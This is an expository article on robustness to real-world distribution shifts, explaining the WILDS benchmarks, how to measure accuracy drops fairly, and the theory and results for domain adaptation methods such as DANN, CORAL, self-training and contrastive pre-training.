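# Robustness to real distribution shifts: how adaptation methods compare with plain supervised training, and how to report results for each shift

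## Distribution shift and how robustness to it is measured

A machine-learning model is often used on data that differ from the data it was trained on. For example, patients may come from a new hospital, photographs from a new camera, or product reviews from new users or a later year. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Researchers have developed many training methods to limit this loss. Comparing them requires being clear about what has shifted and which baseline the loss is measured against.

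In the FMoW (Functional Map of the World) dataset, for example, a model classifies the land use in a satellite image into one of 62 categories, such as shopping mall, road bridge or school. The training images date from before 2013 and cover all five world regions, and the test images are from 2016 or later. *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, a slide presentation by David, Kundaje and colleagues, reports an accuracy of 55.7% in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa.

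The training set contains few African images, but that cannot fully explain the model's low accuracy on newer images from Africa. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) also reports results on held-out images from before 2013, where the model scored 69.1% in Africa and 61.4% in the Americas. Oceania has few training images too, yet accuracy on its newer images is 59.1%. The deficit appears only in newer images from Africa. Koh and colleagues suspect that African infrastructure is more distinctive and changed more over the period, which is plausible but untested.

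### Terms

Each input x (the image) has a label y (the land use), and P(x, y) is the distribution that such pairs come from. In-distribution (ID) test data come from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different one. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. The labeled training data come from source domains, and the final test of the model is on target domains.

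Plain supervised training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n labeled examples, it picks the model f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the user's goal as a small expected loss under the test distribution. A low average loss on enough training data is a good guide to that expected loss when the training and test distributions are the same, but may be a poor one when they differ. No method can handle arbitrary differences, so calling a model "robust" means little without saying to which shifts.

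### What can change

The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), and equally as P(y) P(x|y). That gives three things to watch.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, hospitals stain tissue slides differently, and staining seems to be the main difference between the hospitals in Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset. Koh and colleagues balanced the dataset so that half the image patches in every split contain tumor, so label frequencies can't explain the shift between splits.

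Label frequencies, P(y), can change. A doctor sees more flu in January than in July. Each wildlife camera has its own regular visitors. In FMoW, the African images include far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes than images from elsewhere. (This may contribute to the African deficit, but the label mix did not change nearly as much between the earlier and later images, so it hardly explains why the deficit appears late.)

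The relation between input and label, P(y|x), can change, so that the same input has a different correct label. For example, "sick" is a complaint in some reviews and praise in others. Metal roofs indicate wealthier households in Kenya and Uganda, but may indicate poorer ones in another country. Unlabeled satellite images of that country would show which houses have metal roofs, but not whether those households are richer or poorer.

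In practice these changes occur together. Suppose animals look the same at a new camera but impala are more common there. A blurred brown shape is then more likely to be an impala, so the change in P(y) has also changed P(y|x). Whether P(y|x) changes also depends on the model's input. Transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, bind at different places in different cell types even where the DNA sequence is identical. A model given only the sequence has to make the same prediction for every cell type, but it can make different predictions if it is also given a measurement of which stretches of DNA are accessible in the cell.

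Medical data often combine several kinds of shift. David and colleagues had trouble finding medical datasets suitable for studying shifts across time and hospitals, because label definitions and clinical procedures also changed.

### Two problem settings and ten datasets

Koh and colleagues describe data as a mixture of domains, where each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d. The training distribution is the weighted sum Σ q_train(d) P_d, and the test distribution is Σ q_test(d) P_d, so only the weights change between training and test.

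In domain generalization, the training and test domains do not overlap, as when a model is trained on data from some hospitals and used at another. The usual score is the average over the test data. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training and only the proportions change. The usual score is the one for the worst-performing group, which puts all the test weight on one domain. FMoW combines the two shifts, since its test years are absent from training but its regions are present. The boundary between them is somewhat blurry because a domain can be present in training but very rare.

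WILDS is a suite of ten datasets built around these settings. Its developers worked with specialists in each field and looked for shifts that arise in actual applications, with training data from several labeled domains so that a method could learn robustness from them. They also required that standard models perform substantially worse under the shift. A later release, WILDS 2.0, added unlabeled data. The table gives their results for ERM with the standard networks of the time. The word after each ID score names the comparison used, which the last part of this section explains.

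| Dataset | Task | Domain | Metric | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 (train-to-train) | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumor in a tissue patch | Hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2 (train-to-train) | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment given to cells | Experimental batch | Average accuracy | 39.8 (mixed-to-test) | 29.9 |
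| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict 128 biochemical assay results | Molecular scaffold | Average precision, averaged over assays | 34.4 (random split) | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Locate wheat heads in field photos | Imaging session (place, time, sensor) | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions | 63.3 (mixed-to-test) | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 |
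| FMoW | Classify land use | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 (mixed-to-test) | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate asset wealth from satellite images | Country; urban or rural | Lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.60 (mixed-to-test) | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict stars from review text | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 (average) | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 (train-to-train) | 67.9 |

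The metrics reflect how the models will be used, and the choice of metric strongly affects how large a drop appears. About a third of the iWildCam photos contain no animal, and the species that conservationists most need to track are rare. iWildCam therefore uses macro F1, which computes a score for each species (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and weights all species equally. At new cameras, the model loses 16 points of macro F1 but only about 4 points of average accuracy, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

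PovertyMap shows a similar pattern. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth falls by only 0.04 in unseen countries when urban and rural places are pooled, because much of that correlation comes from distinguishing urban places from rural ones. Within the worse of the two groups, it falls by 0.12.

### Real and synthetic shifts

Many other benchmarks use artificial shifts. ImageNet-C adds noise and other corruptions to ordinary photographs, Colored MNIST recolors handwritten digits, and PACS trains models on cartoons and other stylized pictures, then tests them on photographs. Artificial shifts are attractive because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and often knows the right solution.

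Yu and colleagues reproduce a small example from the literature on invariant learning, in which a number E differs between environments. The cause X₁ has variance E², Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance E², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment, but regressing Y on X₂ gives 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 2/3 when E is 1 and 8/9 when E is 2. X₂ predicts Y well within any one environment, but the coefficient learned there is wrong in the next. The correlation between X₂ and Y is therefore spurious, and a robust method should prefer X₁.

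Success on such shifts may not carry over to others. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can withstand image corruptions and still fail when the data come from a different dataset. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

WILDS is a collection of real shifts that hurt performance, so it doesn't show how often real shifts do so in general. For Camelyon17, WILDS chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most different, and the model does far better (84.9%) at the validation hospital. WILDS also left out real shifts that did little harm. A model that learned to recognize objects in road scenes from day and night images scored slightly higher on the non-daytime images alone (89.7% against 87.1%), and a sentiment classifier lost at most 1.1 points on Amazon reviews from later years.

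### A drop compared with what?

A drop in accuracy should be measured from the score the model would have reached without the shift, so an accuracy of 32.3% under the shift is not enough to calculate it. There are several ways to estimate the score without the shift, and they can give very different estimates.

Write A(a→b) for the score of a model that learns from distribution a and is tested on distribution b. The OOD score is A(train→test). The commonest comparator is train-to-train, A(train→train), for which one needs only some held-out data from the source domains. The trouble is that the two scores then come from different test data, and one set may simply be harder. The train-to-train gap is the sum of two quantities:

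- difference in difficulty = A(train→train) − A(test→test)
- loss from the shift = A(test→test) − A(train→test)

Accuracy can differ between two test sets because of the shift or because one set is harder, and only the loss from the shift concerns robustness. A difference in difficulty can hide that loss, as it did in an experiment with Amazon reviews. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on reviews of books, films, kitchen goods and electronics. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. A model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on them, so the shift lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The first classifier's two scores were still almost equal because the clothing reviews were easier by 7.6 points.

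The drop in a model's score under a distribution shift can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new test set may also be harder. A wheat-head detector trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other images from the same European sessions and 51.2% on images from Australia and North America, a gap of 25.9 points. But some sessions are harder than others, because wheat heads are difficult to tell apart where they grow densely, and some photos have high contrast and heads hidden under leaves. A second detector, whose training set included half of the test images, scored 63.3% on the other half, where the original detector scored 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. On these figures, roughly half of the original gap came from the harder test set.

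The clothing experiment is a test-to-test comparison, A(test→test), which isolates the loss from the shift. It needs about as much labeled data from the target domains as from the source domains, and none of the ten WILDS datasets has that much. The wheat experiment uses a practical substitute, the mixed-to-test comparison, which replaces part of the training set with target data, keeps the training set the same size and tests on the remaining target data. Both models are tested on the same distribution, but the one trained on mixed data has to fit two distributions at once. It may therefore score lower than a model trained on target data alone, so the comparison may understate the loss from the shift. In Camelyon17, the researchers could spare only one of the test hospital's ten slides for training. Adding it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 82.9%, which is best read as a lower bound on the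 accuracy in-distribution training could reach.

For FMoW, the fairer mixed-to-test comparison shrinks the gap in worst-region accuracy from 26.0 points to 16.3, so most of the gap remains. For RxRx1, the gap grows from 6.0 points to 9.9 because the train-to-train test set happened to contain more of a cell type on which the model does badly.

A train-to-train comparison is defensible when there are many domains and the training domains are chosen at random. Koh and colleagues use it for iWildCam's 323 cameras and Py150's 8,421 repositories, though they note that the cameras vary a lot and that a stricter check would be useful.

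A random split shuffles all the data together before dividing them, so the ID and OOD models again have different test sets. OGB-MolPCBA uses a random split partly because each test scaffold (a cluster of structurally similar molecules) contains only one molecule and so can't be divided between training and testing.

The remaining option, common for subpopulation shifts, is to compare accuracy on the worst group with the average. This is convenient when groups are small, but it does not control for differences in difficulty between groups or for chance. Each reviewer in the Amazon test set contributes 75 reviews, so accuracy would be low for some reviewers by chance alone. If the underlying accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer, the measured accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still be 65.4%. The observed figure is 53.8%, so sampling noise alone would produce about 6.5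 points of the 18.1-point gap in the table.

A disparity between groups can arise entirely because one group is harder to predict. Koh and colleagues used records of police stops in New York to predict which pedestrians carried a weapon, with the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons. Among the stops the model flagged, 36.2% of white pedestrians had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of Black pedestrians. Training on the same number of examples, all from Black pedestrians, gave 13.1% for that group. Under-representation is therefore an unlikely cause, and a method for subpopulation shift is unlikely to help. David and colleagues attribute the disparity to biased data, while Koh and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may be less predictive for some groups. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

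The gaps in the table therefore cannot be ranked against each other, because they measure different things. The largest, 36.2 points for CivilComments, is the difference between the average and the worst group, while the 13.7 points for GlobalWheat is the difference between two models on the same images.

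## How the adaptation methods work and what theory says they need

Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to recover some of the accuracy lost to a shift by also training on unlabeled data, usually from the target domain. This is useful because labels are often harder to collect than the data they describe. For example, hospitals accumulate tissue slides in their normal work, but a pathologist has to mark the tumors. Satellites photograph every country, but someone has to visit households to measure their wealth.

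*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with seven methods that use unlabeled data, on the WILDS 2.0 datasets. Domain-invariant methods penalize differences between source and target features, self-training methods train a model on its own predictions, and self-supervised methods pre-train the model on a task that needs no labels. The formulas below follow the WILDS 2.0 versions, which differ in places from the original methods.

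Write a model as f(x) = g(φ(x)). The network φ turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the head g turns the features into a prediction. Every method uses the supervised loss on n labeled source examples,

L_sup = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(A(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where A is a random augmentation, a change to the input that should leave its correct label the same. For ordinary photographs, the strong augmentation in WILDS 2.0 flips the image at random, applies two random operations such as rotation or a change of contrast, and blanks out a patch. The weak augmentation is only the random flip. Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation for text, molecules or wheat photos, so there A leaves x unchanged. ERM minimizes L_sup and ignores the unlabeled data.

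### Matching the features of source and target

Domain-invariant methods minimize L_sup + λ · penalty. The penalty measures how much the features of a source batch differ from those of an unlabeled batch, and λ sets its weight. The hope is that a head that works on source features will also work on target features if the two look the same.

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the means μ and covariance matrices C of the two sets of features:

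penalty = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + ‖C_S − C_T‖²

Each part of the penalty is a sum of squared differences between matching entries. The original method penalized only the covariances. Two distributions can have the same mean and covariances and still differ, for example if one has a single cluster of points and the other has two, so the features can still be distinguishable when the penalty is zero.

DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) can detect more kinds of difference because it uses a second network, the discriminator D, to predict from the features whether an example came from the source or the target. L_D is D's average classification loss. Each training step updates D to reduce L_D, and updates φ and g to reduce L_sup − λL_D. The minus sign pushes φ toward features on which D makes mistakes, so if training succeeds, D can do little better than guess.

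Neither penalty uses target labels. If the features of tumors at a new hospital matched those of healthy tissue at the old ones, and vice versa, either penalty could be as small as if the classes had matched correctly.

### The bound behind feature matching

The argument for matching features rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the bound as the foundation of many later methods and shows how those methods can still fail.

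Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target, and let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all networks of a certain design. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + J.

The distance d(S, T) is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. (Ben-David and colleagues defined it as twice this number and put a factor of ½ in the bound.) The joint error J is the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) that any single classifier h* in H can reach.

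The proof takes three steps:

- If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two classifiers disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
- Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most d(S, T).
- Where they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

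Adding these up gives the bound.

Labeled source data are enough to estimate ε_S(h), and unlabeled data from both domains are enough to estimate d(S, T). But J includes the error of h* on the target, and measuring that requires target labels. With enough target labels, one could measure ε_T(h) directly and would not need the bound.

DANN and CORAL try to reduce the source error and the distance. J also changes as φ changes, because the classifier can only use the information that φ keeps. If φ gives every input the same features, the two domains match perfectly but classification is impossible. That failure would at least be visible, because the source error would also be high.

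Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which a classifier with no errors on the source gets every target example wrong. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 3/2. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies every input in both domains correctly, so J is 0. φ then adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. Both sets of features are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator could tell them apart. However, source features are positive above 1/2 and target features are positive below 1/2, so any prediction is right in one domain and wrong in the other, which raises J to 1.

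The example shows that matched features and a low source error don't guarantee a low target error. Zhao and colleagues chose this φ to demonstrate that, so the example doesn't show that training usually ends this way. They also proved a bound that replaces J with the difference between the correct labelings of the two domains. This requirement is easier to understand, but checking it still takes target labels.

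### When label frequencies differ

In the example above, half of the inputs are positive in both domains. When the label frequencies differ between domains, matching the features exactly is harmful for every choice of φ.

Suppose that positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, and that training has made the two feature distributions identical. The head then predicts "positive" at the same rate q in both domains. A classifier that predicts "positive" at rate q when the true rate is π must be wrong on at least |q − π| of the examples, since even if its mistakes all go in one direction they have to account for the difference. So

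ε_S + ε_T ≥ |q − 0.5| + |0.9 − q| ≥ 0.4.

If the classifier is perfect on the source, then q is 0.5 and it gets at least 40% of the target wrong. Without matched features this limit doesn't apply, because a model could predict "positive" for 50% of the source and 90% of the target and be right every time.

Imperfect matching weakens the limit. If differences in the features make the rate of positive predictions 0.1 higher in the target, the two errors must still sum to at least 0.3.

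The general result is due to Zhao and colleagues. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (distance between label distributions − distance between feature distributions)²

This holds whenever the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, even if source and target inputs pass through different feature networks. For identical feature distributions and label frequencies of 50% and 90%, the formula gives a lower limit of about 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is not always the tightest possible. In their example with inputs on a line, the limit is 0 although the errors sum to 1.

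*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms that learn invariant features while minimizing source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. That seems right if the features match exactly and the label frequencies differ a lot. But if positives rise from 50% to 55%, exact matching only forces the source and target errors to sum to at least 0.05, and a method with a small matching weight λ doesn't match the features exactly. Such a method could gain more from removing irrelevant differences, such as the color of a stain, than it loses to the change in label frequencies.

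Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on handwritten-digit and house-number datasets with different label frequencies. In the four source–target pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The fall in target accuracy fits the theory, although overfitting to the source could also cause it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that methods should account for the label distribution when matching features.

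### Training on the model's own predictions

Self-training uses an existing model's predictions on the target data as labels. It doesn't require source and target features to look alike.

Let p(j|x) be the probability that the model gives to class j. The pseudo-label ŷ is the class with the highest probability. For m unlabeled examples, the method called Pseudo-Label minimizes

L_sup + λ(t) · (1/m) Σ 1[max_j p(j|xᵢ) ≥ τ] · ℓ(f(A(xᵢ)), ŷᵢ).

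The bracket equals 1 if the model's confidence reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so uncertain examples don't count. The model produces new pseudo-labels for every batch. Early predictions are mostly wrong, so the weight λ(t) starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 40% of training.

FixMatch makes the pseudo-label from a weakly augmented view of an image and computes the loss on a strongly augmented view of the same image. For example, if the model confidently predicts "impala" for a flipped photo, FixMatch trains it to predict "impala" when the photo also has different contrast and a missing patch. This is called consistency regularization. The weight λ on the unlabeled loss stays constant, because few examples pass the confidence threshold early in training, so the loss already starts small.

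Noisy Student updates its pseudo-labels much less often. A teacher model trains to convergence on the labeled source data and then labels all the unlabeled data. A student trains to convergence on both datasets, with strong augmentation and with half of the features before its last layer randomly set to zero at each step. The student then becomes the next teacher. Sagawa and colleagues ran two such rounds, with no confidence threshold and equal weight on the labeled and pseudo-labeled losses.

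Self-training can also adapt a model after deployment, when its source data may no longer be available. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, studied several losses for this purpose. With a teacher's probabilities p_t and a student's probabilities p_s, they are:

- hard pseudo-labels: −log p_s(ŷ|x), where ŷ is the teacher's most probable class
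- soft pseudo-labels: −Σ_j p_t(j|x) log p_s(j|x)
- entropy minimization: −Σ_j p_s(j|x) log p_s(j|x)
- robust pseudo-labels: (1 − p_s(ŷ|x)^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

Soft pseudo-labels keep the teacher's uncertainty. Entropy minimization uses no separate teacher and gives a lower loss when the student's predictions are more certain. With two classes, the loss is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 but 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, whichever class is correct. The robust loss is for pseudo-labels that may be wrong, and it never exceeds 1/q. The ordinary loss, −log p, grows without limit as the student's probability p for the pseudo-label approaches zero, so a few wrong pseudo-labels can have a large effect.

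In most of their experiments, Rusak and colleagues changed only the parameters that rescale and shift the network's normalized activations.

With all these methods, a model may learn from its own mistakes and repeat them with more confidence. The methods add no new information about the true labels, so any improvement has to come from the structure of the unlabeled data.

### When self-training provably helps

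*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes what that structure could be. It calls two inputs neighbors if augmentation and small further changes could turn both into the same input. Its domain adaptation theorem has three conditions.

The theory requires that fewer than a third of the target examples in each class have a wrong pseudo-label. Meeting this limit only on average across classes isn't enough.

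Each class must be well connected, a condition that Wei and colleagues call expansion. It applies to every group of examples within a class that is no larger than the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. The group and its neighbors within the class must together have more than three times the group's probability, or make up the whole class.

The classes must also be separate. Augmentation and small changes may alter the true class of only a small share μ of inputs.

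Let c be the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/a, where a is the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. Under these conditions, a classifier that minimizes the loss in the theorem satisfies

final error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

If 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong in the worst class and the expansion factor is at least 5, then c is 5, and the final error is at most half the pseudo-label error plus 2.5μ. If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong overall and μ is 0.1%, this bound is 5.25%. If 30% are wrong in the worst class, c is at most 3.33, and the bound multiplies the pseudo-label error by 0.86 at best. The guaranteed improvement disappears as c approaches 3.

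To see why training can correct wrong pseudo-labels, suppose a classifier always gives neighbors the same label. If it repeats the wrong pseudo-labels on a large group of examples, it must also mislabel the group's neighbors. By expansion, the neighbors with correct pseudo-labels outnumber the group. The classifier would then disagree with more pseudo-labels than the true labeling does, so it would not be the best fit to them.

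The theorem depends on the source distribution only through the pseudo-labels. It can therefore hold even when source and target are so far apart that a discriminator can separate them perfectly, as long as the source model is right often enough in every target class. It is most likely to apply when the shift lowers accuracy moderately across all classes, and it gives no guarantee for a rare species that the model almost always misses.

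The theorem assumes that the pseudo-labels stay fixed and that the training loss explicitly penalizes disagreement between neighbors. Noisy Student comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions within each round. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch change their pseudo-labels throughout training, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where an early mistake alters later pseudo-labels.

It is also hard to check whether a real dataset has enough expansion. Expansion is a property of the full distribution of possible images, and two images in a finite sample are almost never neighbors. Wei and colleagues therefore used an image generator, BigGAN, whose distribution they could search. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbors among the images BigGAN could generate, whereas the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. This makes expansion plausible for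 images like BigGAN's, but it is little evidence that expansion holds for tissue slides or satellite photos.

### Self-supervised pre-training

Self-supervised pre-training trains the model on unlabeled data before using the source labels. In WILDS 2.0, the model starts from the same initial weights as in ERM and learns an artificial task on the unlabeled data. It then gets a new head and is fine-tuned, which means training on labeled source data with L_sup. For FMoW, for example, the initial weights come from training on labeled ImageNet photographs, and the only step added to ERM is training on unlabeled satellite images.

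Masked language modeling is the artificial task for text. It selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. Of these, 80% become a mask marker, 10% become a random token and 10% stay the same. The loss is the sum of −log p(original token | altered text) over the selected tokens. If "pound" and "of" are hidden in "The pound is the currency of the UK", predicting "pound" requires some knowledge of the world and predicting "of" requires some grammar.

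SwAV, the method for images, assigns an image's features to clusters and trains the network to give similar cluster assignments to different augmented views of the same image. The augmentations include cropping, flipping, color changes and blurring. Sagawa and colleagues set the number of clusters to about ten times the number of classes.

SwAV belongs to a group of methods called contrastive learning, which give views of the same image similar features and views of different images dissimilar ones. A version that is easier to analyze minimizes

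−2 E[φ(x)·φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x)·φ(x′))²],

where x and x⁺ are augmented views of one image, and x and x′ come from two images picked independently. The first part rewards similar features for views of the same image. The second penalizes overlap between the features of unrelated images.

It isn't obvious why this should help under a shift, since no part of the loss brings the source and target together. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, explain it using two classes (clocks and butterflies) and two domains (sketches and photos), where only the sketches have labels. A tight crop can make a clock hard to distinguish from a butterfly, and removing color can make a photo resemble a sketch. Augmentation therefore links images across classes and across domains.

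To see what the links do, suppose that an augmented image looks like its own class and domain with probability 0.6, the other class in the same domain with probability 0.2, the same class in the other domain with probability 0.15, and the other class in the other domain with probability 0.05. Contrastive training with three features keeps the three strongest of the four patterns below. A pattern's strength is how much of the linking between images it explains, on a scale where the constant pattern has strength 1. In the last column, the probabilities 0.15 and 0.05 are swapped.

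| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | Strength after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 0.09 | 0.25 |

With the original probabilities, training drops the mixed pattern. A head trained on labeled sketches can't use the constant or domain patterns, since each has the same value for all sketches. It uses the class pattern, which also classifies photos correctly. After the swap, training drops the class pattern and keeps the mixed one. The mixed pattern separates clock sketches from butterfly sketches just as well, but it is reversed for photos, so the head misclassifies all of them.

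In general, augmentation should most often leave both class and domain unchanged, and least often change both. Shen and colleagues proved that contrastive features then transfer to the target domain in a random-graph model with many classes. Their upper bound on the target error shrinks as the number of examples grows, and is lower when links between examples that differ in only class or only domain are much more common than links between examples that differ in both. They also proved that a linear classifier can still tell the domains apart from these features, so the features need not be domain-invariant.

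They constructed another case in which contrastive features give no target errors, while ERM and DANN can each minimize their own loss and still get a third of the target wrong. Some target inputs in this case are out of reach of any augmentation of a labeled source input. ERM may label them arbitrarily, and DANN may match them to the wrong class. (Other solutions that minimize the ERM or DANN loss may do better, so this shows a possible failure rather than an inevitable one.)

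Shen and colleagues tested the account on images. They estimated the strength of a link by training a classifier to tell two groups of augmented images apart, so a higher error means a stronger link. On DomainNet, a dataset of photos, sketches and other styles of picture, the average error was 32.9% for groups that differed only in class, 27.4% for groups that differed only in domain, and 25.1% for groups that differed in both. These figures met the theory's condition, but the last two are close. A second estimate, which started from a large pre-trained model, also met the condition, but its errors were much lower, at 1.4%, 4.6% and 0.5%. The measured strength of the links therefore depends heavily on the method used.

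The estimated links also predicted which transfers between domains would go well. A formula with two fitted exponents accounted for 78% of the variation in SwAV's target accuracy over 12 pairs of domains, after adjusting for how hard each target was. The same approach accounted for an average of only 21% for the other methods. Twelve pairs are few, so an experiment on Living-17, a dataset derived from ImageNet, is more convincing. Shen and colleagues pre-trained only on images that a classifier could most confidently assign to one domain, which removed the images most likely to link the domains. This lowered target accuracy by 4% to 16% compared with random subsets of the same size.

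SwAV features still differed between domains. On DomainNet, a classifier identified the domain from them with 8% error, compared with 14% from DANN features, although the two methods had nearly the same target accuracy. Adaptation can therefore work without features that are invariant across domains.

### Which shifts should yield

In all of these theories, unlabeled target data cannot reveal a change in P(y|x), such as when metal roofs indicate wealth in one country and poverty in another. If the satellite images of two such countries looked the same, an adaptation method would receive the same labeled source data and the same kind of unlabeled images for both, so it would produce the same model. If the correct answer differs for 30% of the images, the model's error rates in the two countries must sum to at least 30%. To the extent that the countries in PovertyMap differ in this way, theory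 gives no reason to expect unlabeled images to help much.

The most promising shifts change how the inputs look but not their labels, especially if an augmentation can imitate the change. Camelyon17 is a good candidate because random color changes resemble the differences in staining between hospitals, so they should link tumor tissue at one hospital to tumor tissue at another. Its labels are also balanced, so the objection to feature matching based on label frequencies doesn't apply. In the WILDS 2.0 experiment, SwAV improved accuracy on Camelyon17, but DANN, which matches features, reduced it despite the balanced labels.

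Changes in label frequencies should hurt domain-invariant methods most. If features had the same distribution at every iWildCam camera, they could not reflect which species are common at each one. Self-training does not have this problem in principle, but its pseudo-labels must be mostly right for every species, including rare ones.

Matching two distributions does little to help with subpopulation shift. In CivilComments, the labeled and unlabeled comments come from the same distribution, so a domain-invariant method has no difference to remove. The theorems also bound only the average error over the target, which guarantees little about worst-group accuracy. A model with an average error of 5% could get every example wrong in a group that makes up 5% of the data.

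The theory covered here does not closely fit every method. Shen and colleagues analyze augmented images and give no condition for masked language modeling. Their analysis also assumes pre-training on unlabeled data from both domains, whereas Sagawa and colleagues ran SwAV on unlabeled target data alone where they had it. Success in that setting would be encouraging but would not directly confirm the theorem.

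We can't tell from a bound whether a method will work on a given dataset, even when the bound's assumptions are reasonable. The conditions for self-training, for example, are sufficient but not necessary. ERM misclassifies about two-thirds of the newer African images in FMoW, so at least one land-use category there must exceed the limit of one-third wrong pseudo-labels. Noisy Student still improved worst-region accuracy on FMoW by three percentage points.

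Upper bounds also cannot rank methods, because a method with a higher upper bound may have a lower actual error. Bounds cannot show whether a method beats ERM either. In the example with 50% and 90% positives, a model with perfectly matched features must have error rates that sum to at least 0.4. If ERM's error rates sum to 0.5, feature matching could still do better, but checking this would require labeled target data.

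## The WILDS 2.0 experiment: unlabeled data on eight real shifts

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether unlabeled data help on real shifts, using eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They gathered 14.5 million unlabeled examples for these datasets, making each one 3 to 13 times larger. They did not change the labeled training, validation and test sets or the metrics.

WILDS 2.0 leaves out Py150 and RxRx1. Py150 is a code completion task, so its data always comes with labels, because any piece of code already contains the tokens to predict. For RxRx1, unlabeled images are not typically available.

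### The unlabeled data

Unlabeled examples can come from the source, validation or target domains, or from extra domains that supply no labeled data. Sagawa and colleagues used one type for each dataset. They chose target data where they had it, because a method can then adapt directly to the test distribution. They used extra data for iWildCam and CivilComments, which have no unlabeled target data.

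| Dataset | Labeled training examples | Unlabeled examples used | Origin of the unlabeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 129,809 | 819,120 | 3,215 extra cameras |
| Camelyon17 | 302,436 | 600,030 | Test hospital |
| FMoW | 76,863 | 173,208 | Test years |
| PovertyMap (first of five splits) | 9,797 | 55,275 | Test countries |
| GlobalWheat | 2,943 | 8,997 | Test sessions |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 350,343 | 517,048 | Test scaffolds |
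| CivilComments | 269,038 | 1,551,515 | Extra comments, with no record of the groups they mention |
| Amazon | 245,502 | 268,761 | Test reviewers |

The unlabeled examples never include the labeled test examples, and they don't always resemble them. About half of Camelyon17's labeled patches contain tumor, but its unlabeled patches are sampled at random from each slide, where about 95% of patches contain none. So the label-frequency objection to feature matching applies to Camelyon17 after all.

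To see how much this could matter, suppose training has made the source features and the unlabeled target features identical, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the source. It then predicts "tumor" for half of the patches in both domains. Only 5% of the unlabeled patches contain tumor, so at least 45% are healthy patches that it misclassifies, or at least 47% of all healthy patches. If its error rate on healthy patches is the same in the balanced test set, its accuracy there can't exceed 76%. Real training doesn't match features exactly, so this isn't a prediction for DANN or CORAL.

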